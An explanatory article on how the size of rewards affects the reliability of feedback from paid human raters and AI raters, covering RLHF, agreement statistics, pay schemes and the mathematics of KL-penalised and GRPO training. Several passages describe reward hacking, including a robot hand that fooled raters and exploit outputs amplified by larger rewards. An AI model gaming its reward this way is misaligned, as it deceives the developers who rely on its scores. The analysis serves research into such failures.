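# How the size of a reward affects the reliability of feedback from human raters and AI models

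## Feedback, reliability and the size of a reward

In AI development, feedback is a judgement of a system's output that developers use to train or evaluate that system. It may be a label such as "harmful", a score out of five, a choice between two answers, or a written critique. Raters, who give the feedback, may be people, mostly paid, or AI models that developers prompt or train to score other models' work. Whether a larger reward improves feedback is partly a question about people and money, which economists and psychologists have studied for decades. It is also a newer question about models, for which "reward" means something else.

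Human feedback is expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. A typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Anthropic hires workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card that ConductAtlas reproduces. In that passage, the company commits to "fair and ethical compensation" and leaves the detailed standards to its procurement contracts. An earlier Anthropic document, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data for the Claude 4 models. Lambert notes that it is not publicly known how much of the feedback behind the latest models comes from people and how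 much from other models.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known use of feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. First, raters judge a model's outputs. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts those judgements. Finally, they train the original model, now called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF has roots in revealed preference theory, the view in economics that we can infer what people want from what they choose.

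Raters mostly compare answers, because it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. They commonly see two answers to the same prompt and rate them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. If both answers are wrong, the label records only that one was less bad.

To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

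$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.2 and B scores 0, the formula gives A a 90% chance of winning. Scores of 12.2 and 10 give the same result because only the difference between scores matters, as the RLHF Book (the online edition of Lambert's textbook) explains. In training, an algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the formula assigns as high a probability as possible to the choices raters made.

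The same example shows the effect of careless feedback. Suppose attentive raters pick A nine times in ten, and then half of them stop reading and click at random. A now wins seven times in ten, and the gap in scores that fits the data falls from 2.2 to about 0.85. Random clicking weakens the signal but leaves A ahead, and a developer can make up for much of the loss by buying more comparisons.

Raters can also disagree for reasons other than carelessness. Giving each answer a single score is a simplification, and the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists ways in which people's preferences break the assumptions behind it. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular for complex choices, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

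In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers have usually subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with:

$$\text{training reward} = r - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has drifted from the starting model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily this drift is penalised. The penalty is there because, as Lambert describes in *Regularization*, a policy that optimises too hard against a reward model can end up producing repeated text, stray changes of language or arithmetic that can be followed but gives absurd answers.

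Such failures are possible because the score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without that quality. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw the three-dimensional scene in flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it only looked as though it was grasping. Training reinforced this movement because it fooled the raters, so a rater's accuracy on a model's early outputs may not hold for its later ones.

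Other versions of the pipeline drop the human rater, the reward model or both. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended work, developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. An AI rater assesses the answer against each criterion, and the results are combined into a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this extends training beyond subjects with checkable answers but makes it depend heavily on the quality of the AI rater.

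### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Accuracy is how often feedback matches the correct answer or, where there is no settled answer, a trusted reference judgement. Consistency is how often the same item gets the same judgement, either from different raters or from one rater on different occasions. According to *Consistency is Key* (2023), research on labelled text routinely reports agreement between raters but rarely reports how often raters agree with their own earlier answers. In the paper's experiments, annotators gave inconsistent answers across four language tasks.

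Raw agreement makes raters look better than they are, because two people guessing at random between two labels will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests and agree on 70. Given how often each of them uses each label, chance alone would produce agreement on 54. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that they filled:

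$$\kappa = \frac{0.70-0.54}{1-0.54} \approx 0.35$$

Correcting for chance agreement can also make a large difference for AI raters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) tested 21 of them and found that 85% agreement with human experts on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

Even a perfect kappa would not establish accuracy. Three raters might compare two answers to the question of whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. One answer is yes and the other, correctly, is no. If all three raters grew up with the myth, they might choose yes, and choose it again a month later. They would agree completely with one another and with their own earlier judgements, but be wrong every time. A bonus would improve accuracy only if it led one of them to look up the answer.

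AI raters can have the same problem. Norman and colleagues observe that a model which always prefers the first answer will repeat its choices perfectly, whatever the answers contain. Two of the models they tested partly fit this pattern, with repeat reliability above 0.95 and a marked bias towards one position.

Adding more AI raters does not reliably fix this either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct label. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent raters with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.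 Better models still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

A shared error harms the reward model more than random clicking does. If nine raters in ten prefer the wrong answer, the fitted gap is again 2.2, but in the wrong answer's favour, and more comparisons from the same kind of rater only make that estimate more precise. A reward that raises consistency may therefore leave accuracy unchanged.

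A rater is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their accuracy. If they claim to be 90% sure on each of 100 comparisons, about 90 should turn out right, and if only 70 do, they are overconfident. Someone who answers by flipping a coin and reports 50% confidence is calibrated, but their answers are useless. Calibration still has practical value. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes weighting training signals by the confidence raters express and giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

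### What a rater's pay depends on

Employers can pay raters a flat rate, which is the same whatever the quality of the work, or use performance-based pay, which depends on measured quality. A fixed fee per item counts as flat pay because a careless judgement earns as much as a careful one, and Casper and colleagues observe that raters who work for such fees have an incentive to cut corners. Under performance-based pay, an employer might add a bonus for passing a quality threshold or pay for each correct answer. To measure quality, employers often mix in gold questions, which are items to which they already know the answer.

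The size of a payment is separate from the rule for who earns it. The sums below are invented, for a batch of work with 20 gold questions.

| Pay rule | Smaller payment | Larger payment | What one more correct gold answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | $10 | $20 | Nothing, at either size |
| Threshold bonus | $10, plus $2 for 16 or more correct | $10, plus $10 for 16 or more correct | The whole bonus if it is the sixteenth, otherwise nothing |
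| Pay per correct answer | 50 cents each | $1 each | 50 cents or $1 |

Doubling flat pay doubles a rater's earnings without increasing the reward for a correct answer. It might still affect reliability by attracting different workers or keeping good ones, but that is a different mechanism from rewarding care. Under the threshold bonus, a rater who is sure of getting 18 right, or sure of getting no more than 10, has little to gain from trying harder. An experiment that compares $10 flat with $10 plus a $10 bonus changes both the size of the reward and the rule for earning it, so its result can't be attributed to either alone.

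Performance-based pay also needs a standard to measure performance against. Open-ended comparisons often have no known answer, so an employer may reward raters for agreeing with each other instead. In the Great Wall example, all three raters would receive the bonus because they agreed.

How much any of these schemes can achieve depends on why raters make mistakes. Casper and colleagues distinguish errors caused by limited time, attention or care, which they consider fixable, from errors that remain because a task is too hard to judge. In one study they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. Higher pay can plausibly make raters more attentive, which helps on effort-responsive tasks, where trying harder yields better work. It is less clear how higher pay would help a rater who has already looked carefully and cannot see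 the error.

### What a larger reward means for a model

For an AI rater, "a larger reward" can mean a larger promise in the prompt, such as $200 for a correct verdict instead of $20. Usually nobody pays the money. The promise is part of the text that the model processes, and any effect comes from the way the model's existing parameters respond to those words. The promise doesn't change the parameters, so it has no effect on later prompts that leave it out.

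A larger reward can also mean a larger number in training. Developers can train an AI rater by the same methods as any other policy, comparing its verdicts with known answers and giving, say, 10 for a correct verdict instead of 1. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that being able to check an answer does not determine how much to reward it, so someone has to choose the number.

The reward's weight can also grow relative to the penalties that restrain the policy while the number itself stays the same. Lowering $\lambda$ in the formula above does this by reducing the penalty for each unit of drift from the starting model. Lambert shows in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that, with a KL penalty, the ideal policy depends on the reward divided by the penalty's weight, so doubling every reward has the same effect on that policy as halving $\lambda$. But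 several recent training recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty, so the effect of a larger number depends on other parts of the training algorithm.

Both kinds of training reward work differently from wages. Pay affects a person's work only through that person's own decisions. Someone offered $1 per correct answer can decline the job, or accept it and click at random. In training, the algorithm uses the reward to calculate a change to the model's parameters and then makes that change. The model receives nothing it could spend or refuse, and the changed parameters continue to affect its judgments after the rewards stop.

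## What theory predicts when the reward grows

Economists analyse pay and quality with the principal-agent model. The principal, here a company that buys feedback, wants careful work from the agent, here a rater, who has to make the effort. The company sees the labels but not the care that went into them, so it has to tie pay to something it can measure. In the textbook version, the rater chooses the level of quality at which expected pay most outweighs the burden of effort, and the company sets its pay rule with that in mind.

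### What a rater weighs up

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, changed one part of this model to explain their own experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers there do not know exactly what an employer will accept, so the model uses their beliefs about it. With a base payment $p$ and a bonus $b$, a worker chooses the quality $q$ that maximises

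$$p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment for work of quality $q$. The last term, $c(q)$, is the cost of producing that quality.

This matters most for flat pay. If a worker is certain of the base payment, a higher $p$ gives no reason to take more care. But if the worker thinks the employer may reject careless work, a higher $p$ strengthens the reason to take care. So a rise in flat pay can improve quality, and a promise to accept all work can lower it.

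To see when a bonus works, suppose that there are only two levels of quality, careless and careful. Write $\Delta c$ for the extra cost of careful work, and $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{bonus}}$ for the amounts by which care raises the chance of each payment. The bonus changes the worker's choice only if

$$p\,\Delta_{\text{base}} \;<\; \Delta c \;<\; p\,\Delta_{\text{base}} + b\,\Delta_{\text{bonus}}$$

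Suppose a worker needs $1 to make up for the extra effort of being careful. Care raises the chance of earning a $2 base payment by 10 percentage points and the chance of earning a bonus by 50. Without the bonus, care adds only 20 cents to expected pay, so the worker stays careless. The worker becomes careful only if the bonus exceeds $1.60. A $1.50 bonus therefore doesn't improve the work, and a $16 bonus improves it no more than a $1.70 bonus does.

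The inequality also covers cases in which no realistic bonus would help. Careful work may take so little effort that workers do it without a bonus, or so much that no bonus the employer could afford would make it worthwhile. If the threshold is so low that careless work also passes, $\Delta_{\text{bonus}}$ is close to zero, and multiplying it by a larger $b$ makes little difference.

In this model, raising a payment never lowers quality, because better work is at least as likely to earn each payment. The increase therefore adds at least as much to the value of good work as to the value of bad work.

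### From effort to accuracy

To make predictions about feedback, the theory also needs a link between effort and labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) offers two such links. Both use a commitment level $\theta$ between 0 and 1, which the rater chooses and the company cannot see.

One is a mixture. The rater judges an item carefully with probability $\theta$ and otherwise clicks at random. The other puts commitment inside the Bradley–Terry formula:

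$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta (r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $\theta$ acts as an inverse temperature, a term from physics, where a higher temperature makes a system's state more random. At $\theta = 1$ the formula takes its ordinary form, and at $\theta = 0$ every option is equally likely to be chosen.

The two models differ on easy items. If fully committed raters judge a pair of answers correctly 99% of the time, halving their commitment lowers accuracy to about 75% in the mixture but only to 91% in the Bradley–Terry version, where someone who is skimming can still see a wide gap in quality. If skimming is the usual failure, an employer will learn little about a rater's work on hard items from very easy gold questions. In both models commitment cannot exceed 1, so higher pay can raise accuracy only to the level a rater reaches when fully committed.

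A worked example with the mixture shows what this implies for the size of a payment. The numbers are invented. Careful work is 90% accurate and random clicking 50%. The rater is careful on a share $h$ of items, at an effort cost equivalent to $0.05h^2$ dollars per item, so each further increase in care costs more than the last. The employer pays $b$ dollars per correct answer. Accuracy is $0.5 + 0.4h$, and the rater's net gain per item is

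$$b\,(0.5+0.4h) - 0.05h^2$$

At the margin, the rater gains $0.4b$ and gives up $0.1h$ per unit of care. The rater adds care until the two are equal, so $h = 4b$, capped at 1.

| Pay per correct answer | Share of items judged carefully | Accuracy | Agreement between two such raters | Average pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 20% | 58% | 51% | 2.9 cents |
| $0.25 | 100% | 90% | 82% | 22.5 cents |
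| $1.00 | 100% | 90% | 82% | 90 cents |

The agreement column assumes that the raters make their errors independently. Raising pay from 5 to 25 cents changes the labels substantially, but raising it from 25 cents to $1 quadruples the cost and leaves the labels the same. An experiment that compared only 25 cents and $1 would correctly show no difference between them, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that pay has no effect.

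The employer does not need to know every answer. If one item in ten is a gold question, meaning one whose answer the employer knows, and the rater can't tell which, paying $2.50 for each correct gold answer creates the same average incentive as paying 25 cents for every correct answer. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount affects whether the rater takes the job, but not how carefully they do it.

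### Threshold bonuses and linear pay

The example assumes that raters care only about average earnings. Most people are risk-averse, and would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $200 or nothing. Any pay rule based on a sample of checked items makes raters' earnings depend partly on luck, so the employer has to pay them extra to accept that risk.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how far the company's result falls short of what it would be if the company could see quality directly. With linear pay, which rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checked items. They prove that no pay rule can beat this rate. With a threshold bonus, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. If those rates held exactly, checking 10,000 items instead of 100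 would cut the shortfall a hundredfold under linear pay but only about 14-fold under a threshold bonus.

Thresholds do worse because raters adjust their effort to them. Suppose the bonus requires 80% correct. With 20 gold questions, a rater who is right 85% of the time has an 83% chance of passing, so a wider margin is worth some effort. With 1,000 gold questions, a rater who is right 83% of the time passes more than 99% of the time, and more care would barely improve the chance of a bonus. Measuring quality more precisely therefore lets raters safely settle closer to the threshold. The margin they keep shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold questions, so some risk of narrowly missing the bonus always remains.

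A threshold also changes how quality responds to the size of the bonus. Suppose the rater from the worked example has a batch of 200 items, including 20 hidden gold questions, and earns a bonus for getting at least 16 of those 20 right. Full care on the whole batch takes effort the rater values at $10. If we ignore risk aversion, the rater's best choices are as follows.

| Bonus for 16 of 20 | Accuracy the rater chooses |
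|---|---|
| $6 | 51% |
| $12 | 84% |
| $24 | 89% |

At $6 the bonus isn't worth the effort, so the rater clicks almost at random. At around $9 it becomes worthwhile, and accuracy jumps past the threshold. The rater is then already likely to pass, so a much larger bonus improves accuracy little. Under linear pay, the same rater would improve gradually from the first cent.

The advantage of linear pay depends on raters being able to choose any level of care. *How Humans Help LLMs* notes an earlier result by Frick and colleagues that when agents can choose from only a few effort levels, a threshold bonus is the best rule and its shortfall vanishes exponentially fast. Liu and colleagues consider a continuous choice more natural for annotation, which seems right because a rater can skim a little more or a little less.

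Better checks can partly replace a larger reward. In the same model, an item passes its check with probability $(1+c\eta)/2$, where $\eta$ is the rater's commitment and $c$ measures how closely the check tracks that commitment. The information in each check is $c^2/(1-c^2\eta^2)$. At a commitment of 0.8, halving $c$ from 1 to 0.5 cuts that information by a factor of about nine, so the employer would need about nine times as many checks under linear pay.

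When experts and raters legitimately disagree, $c$ is low for expert checks. The paper therefore proposes showing raters the same item twice and rewarding them for giving the same answer both times. This works if careless raters click at random, as the model assumes. A rater who always chose the first answer would pass every time, unless the employer swapped the order of the answers the second time.

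### How more pay could make judgements worse

Two accounts of why payment might backfire each drop one of the assumptions made so far.

Crowding out is the idea that payment can weaken a person's other motives for taking care, such as interest in the task or pride in doing it well. Ho and colleagues allow for such motives by letting $c(q)$ be negative, so that people can find good work rewarding in itself, but in their model the payment does not change $c(q)$. According to the crowding-out account it does, because money turns a favour or a matter of pride into a transaction. A bonus may also lead people to think that the employer expects the work to be unpleasant, or does not trust them to do it properly.

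Suppose the rater in the worked example is unpaid but values each correct answer at 10 cents. Care is then 40% and accuracy 66%. If any payment destroys that motive, a payment of 5 cents lowers accuracy to 58%, 10 cents returns it to 66%, and 25 cents raises it to 90%. On this account, small payments reduce accuracy, but a large enough payment makes up for the lost motive. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with this pattern but add that psychologists disagree about the explanation.

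Theories of choking under pressure do not assume that trying harder leads to better work. High stakes may cause worry, which takes up the attention and working memory that a difficult judgement needs. They may also make people monitor steps that they normally carry out without thinking, which can disrupt those steps, as when a pianist stumbles after starting to watch their own fingers. In the example, the rater would judge every item carefully at $100 per answer, but careful work might now be 80% accurate instead of 90%.

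Crowding out should appear at small payments, where people spend less time and effort, while choking should appear at very large ones, where people do worse despite trying as hard as they can. Crowding out seems the more likely risk in ordinary labelling, which pays cents per item, although a rater who could lose their main source of income over one failed check may feel a lot of pressure.

### Paying for honest confidence

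The pay rules so far reward answers. An employer who also wants to know how sure a rater is needs a rule under which honesty pays best. Simply paying more for confident correct answers would encourage everyone to claim certainty. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives the highest expected payment for reporting one's true belief. A common one, the quadratic or Brier rule, subtracts the squared error. If a rater states confidence $q$ that their answer is right, the employer pays $S\,[1-(1-q)^2]$ when it is right and $S\,[1-q^2]$ when it is wrong. For a rater whose true belief is $t$, the expected payment is

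$$S\,\big[\,1 - t(1-t) - (q-t)^2\,\big]$$

The report $q$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $q = t$. Increasing the scale $S$ therefore does not change the best report, but it raises the average loss from reporting anything else. Someone who is 70% sure but claims certainty loses an average of 9 cents when $S$ is $1, and 90 cents when it is $10.

A larger scale also gives the rater more reason to read carefully. A rater who has not read the item can only report 50%, which earns $0.75S$. A rater who reads carefully is 90% sure and earns $0.91S$ on average. With the effort costs used earlier, the rater judges every item carefully once $S$ reaches about 63 cents.

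A report of 50% pays $0.75S$ whether the answer is right or wrong, so risk-averse raters will move their reports towards 50%, and more strongly as the sums grow. Larger payments could therefore make these raters less well calibrated even as they became more accurate.

### Paying for agreement

A scoring rule needs a known answer. If an employer instead pays raters for agreeing with each other, each rater's reward for care depends on what the other does. Suppose two raters like the one above judge the same items and make independent errors. The first judges a share $h$ of the items carefully, and the second a share $g$. Their answers match with probability $0.5 + 0.32hg$. If a match pays $m$ dollars, the first rater's best choice is $h = 3.2\,m\,g$, again capped at 1.

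If $g$ is zero, so is $h$. A rater gains nothing by reading carefully when their partner clicks at random, so mutual carelessness is an equilibrium at any payment, meaning that neither rater can do better by changing their behaviour alone. When the payment is below about 31 cents per match, it is the only equilibrium. Above that, mutual care is also an equilibrium, so raters can sustain careful work but won't necessarily do it.

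Raters can earn even more by coordinating on something unrelated to quality. If both always choose the first answer, they match every time without reading anything. At $1 per match, each earns $1 per item, while two careful raters each earn 82 cents on average and put in effort worth 5 cents. At $10 per match, the earnings are $10 and $8.20, so a larger payment increases the advantage of always choosing the first answer.

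Paying for agreement also discourages minority opinions. A rater who privately thinks an answer is wrong, but expects most others to call it right, earns more by calling it right. Peer prediction was designed to fix this. The employer uses one rater's report to forecast what another rater will say, then pays the first rater according to the forecast's score under a proper scoring rule. A report of "wrong" raises the forecast chance that the other rater will also say "wrong", even if that chance stays below half. If the employer has correctly modelled how raters' judgements are related and the other rater is honest, an honest report gives the best forecast. As with any proper scoring rule, scaling up the payment leaves the best report unchanged and increases the expected loss from departing from it.

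The condition that the other rater is honest still applies. If the other rater reports without reading, nothing in the item helps to predict their report, so uninformative equilibria remain. Some designs make these equilibria less attractive by subtracting the rate at which two raters agree on unrelated items. Carelessness is still an equilibrium under this rule, but it is less profitable. Two raters who always choose the first answer agree on all items, related or not, so they earn nothing, while two careful raters earn 32 cents per item at a $1 scale if the right answer comes first half the time.

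### The policy that a training reward favours

In training, no one chooses how hard to work. The question becomes which policy scores highest under the formula that the algorithm maximises, and for a reward with a KL penalty there is an exact answer. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of producing output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the new policy's. The aim is to maximise

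$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

with the probabilities summing to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Adding a multiplier $\nu$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \nu = 0$$

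Solving for $\pi(y)$, with a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

The best policy's probabilities are the starting probabilities, each multiplied by an exponential of the reward and then rescaled to sum to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

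The reward enters only through $r/\lambda$, so multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the coefficient $\lambda$ by it. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) combines the two in a single ratio, $\lambda/a$, where $a$ is the overall scale of the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt has no effect. Scaling up the reward therefore matters only because it widens the gap between the rewards for good and bad outputs.

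*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Quadrupling the reward is then like counting the same evidence four times, which is harmless if the evidence is sound.

Suppose the starting model produces some exploit, an output that the reward model scores too highly, 1% of the time, and that the exploit scores 2 points more than everything else. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula multiplies the exploit's odds, initially 1 to 99, by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises the exploit's share of outputs to about 7%. Doubling all rewards raises this share to about 36%, and multiplying them by four raises it to about 97%, even though the reward model's ranking of outputs has not changed.

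By the same arithmetic, a larger reward can make a rater more accurate. Suppose an AI rater starts with a 60% chance of giving the correct verdict on an item and is then trained with a reward for being correct. Its ideal policy gives the correct verdict 80% of the time with a reward of 1, and 99% of the time with a reward of 4. If the answer key is wrong on that item, the reward multiplies the odds of the wrong verdict by the same factor. A larger reward makes the rater follow the key more closely, so the gain in real accuracy depends on how accurate the key is.

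The formula also assumes that training can reach any distribution of outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it can't, for rewards that are either 1 or 0. The ideal policy would keep the starting model's variety among the correct outputs. If training can't reach that policy, the algorithm has to trade a higher share of correct outputs against closeness to the starting model, and a large reward favours correctness. For example, one policy might be varied and correct 99% of the time, while another always repeats one correct output and has a KL divergence from the starting model that is higher by 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the repetitive policy scores higher once the reward for a correct output exceeds 500. A rater trained to write critiques might likewise end up repeating a single safe one.

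### When the scale of the reward cancels out

Many developers now use a different algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every reward is ten times larger, so are the numerator and $s$, and the advantage is unchanged. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out this invariance and shows that GRPO's long-run policy does not have the exponential form derived above. When GRPO includes a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards is therefore no longer equivalent to dividing the penalty's coefficient, because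 lowering the coefficient still lets the policy move further from the reference policy, while multiplying the rewards has no effect.

That holds only when all the rewards grow in proportion. Developers often add several rewards together, and their relative weights still matter. Suppose an AI rater in training earns one reward for a correct verdict and another for using the required format. It produces four responses to one prompt: correct and well formatted, correct but badly formatted, wrong but well formatted, and wrong and badly formatted.

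| Weight on correctness | Weight on format | Total rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 20, 10, 10, 0 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 11, 10, 1, 0 | 1.09, 0.90, −0.90, −1.09 |

Multiplying both weights by ten changes almost nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. The cancellation is very slightly inexact because programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.0001. The difference would be noticeable only if the rewards were about as small as that constant. Multiplying only the weight on correctness, however, makes training clearly reinforce a badly formatted correct verdict, which was neutral before.

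Relative weights can also change by accident. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that rewards that vary more across a group have more influence on the total, whatever weights the developer intended. In a tool-calling task in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the format reward is 0 or 1 while the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, so correctness has more influence before anyone sets a weight. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a case in which one reward overwhelmed another purely because of its scale, and accuracy fell.

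In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately before adding them up, so that only deliberate weights determine how much each reward counts. Even these weights may not work as intended if one goal is much easier than another, because the model may keep pursuing the easier goal despite its smaller weight. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder goal has been met, which changes the rule for earning the reward instead of its size.

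Some training recipes, including DeepSeek-V3.2's, leave out the division by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while rewards of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1, so scale matters again. How much it matters depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns advantages into changes to the parameters. A simple optimiser takes a step twice as large when the rewards double, but common ones such as Adam divide each step by the typical size of recent steps, which removes much of the difference.

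### Rare errors with very large rewards

The exploit in the earlier example had an advantage of 2 points. A developer can always contain the damage from errors of that size by raising $\lambda$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail when a few outputs have enormous errors. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

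Their argument turns on the price of reward hacking in KL divergence. Suppose a policy copies the starting model except that, with a small probability $c/t$, it produces an output whose error is at least $t$. Average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{error}>t)}$$

If the tail is exponential, so that $\Pr(\text{error}>t)=e^{-t}$, the logarithm grows about as fast as $t$ and the required KL divergence stays near $c$. A gain of 10 points then requires a KL divergence of about 10, however the policy obtains it. If the tail is heavy, say $1/t^2$, the logarithm hardly grows. With $c = 10$ and $t$ equal to a million, the policy gains at least 10 points on average by producing the faulty output once in 100,000 answers, while the other 99,999 are no better than before. This requires a KL divergence of about 0.00016.

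A larger penalty cannot fix this. With a heavy-tailed error, the constant $Z$ in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every value of $\lambda$, so there is no best policy at any scale of reward. Real models produce outputs of limited length, so the error has a maximum, but that maximum may be large enough for the problem to remain.

The same paper proves a more encouraging result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality. If quality has no upper limit, lowering $\lambda$ towards zero raises the true quality of the best policy without limit, so scaling up an imperfect reward would only help. Whether a larger reward helps can therefore depend on the tail of the errors, which a reward model's average accuracy does not measure.

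Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring sequences found one so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL and gain less than 0.03 points. These results are reassuring about those models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. They also note that a policy with rare, extreme errors is only one of many that score highly, so training may not find it. Bounding the reward prevents the problem. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that capping the reward had a similar effect to raising the KL coefficient.

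### Where pay and training reward part ways

In theory, a rater maximises pay minus the cost of effort, much as a training algorithm maximises reward minus a penalty for drift. Both outcomes depend on the size of the reward relative to the cost or penalty, so halving the cost of effort in the worked example has the same effect on care as doubling the bonus.

But the employer can only guess at a rater's cost of effort, whereas the developer sets $\lambda$. Raters also respond to the pay rule as they understand it, while the algorithm applies the reward exactly as recorded, including any mistakes.

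Larger rewards also have different limits for human raters and models. Once a human rater is fully careful, extra money is wasted, because accuracy stays at the level their skill allows. A training reward can change what a model is able to do, and a larger one keeps concentrating the policy on whatever scores best, so an oversized reward can turn a 1% fault into the model's normal behaviour. Crowding out and choking have no counterpart in the training formulas. If an AI rater gets worse as its training reward grows, the likely causes are in the answer key, the weights and the tail of the errors.

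A reward promised in a prompt is not part of a training formula, and the principal-agent model would cover it only if the AI rater behaved like someone who expects to be paid. The rater might behave this way to some extent because it learned from text written by people who do, but the theory gives no reason to expect the effect to grow with the amount promised.

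## Laboratory experiments that raise the stakes of a task

If the theories of crowding out and choking are right, very small and very large payments can both make people do worse. Laboratory experiments can test this directly because the experimenter can randomly assign people to different payments. The groups then differ in skill and interest only by chance, so a large enough difference in their results can be attributed to the money.

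Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments with no, low or high performance-based pay. The most common result was no effect on average performance. Higher pay often improved performance on tasks where more effort helps, typically ones that involved judgement. It also usually narrowed the spread of results, which would make raters' work more predictable even if the average stayed the same.

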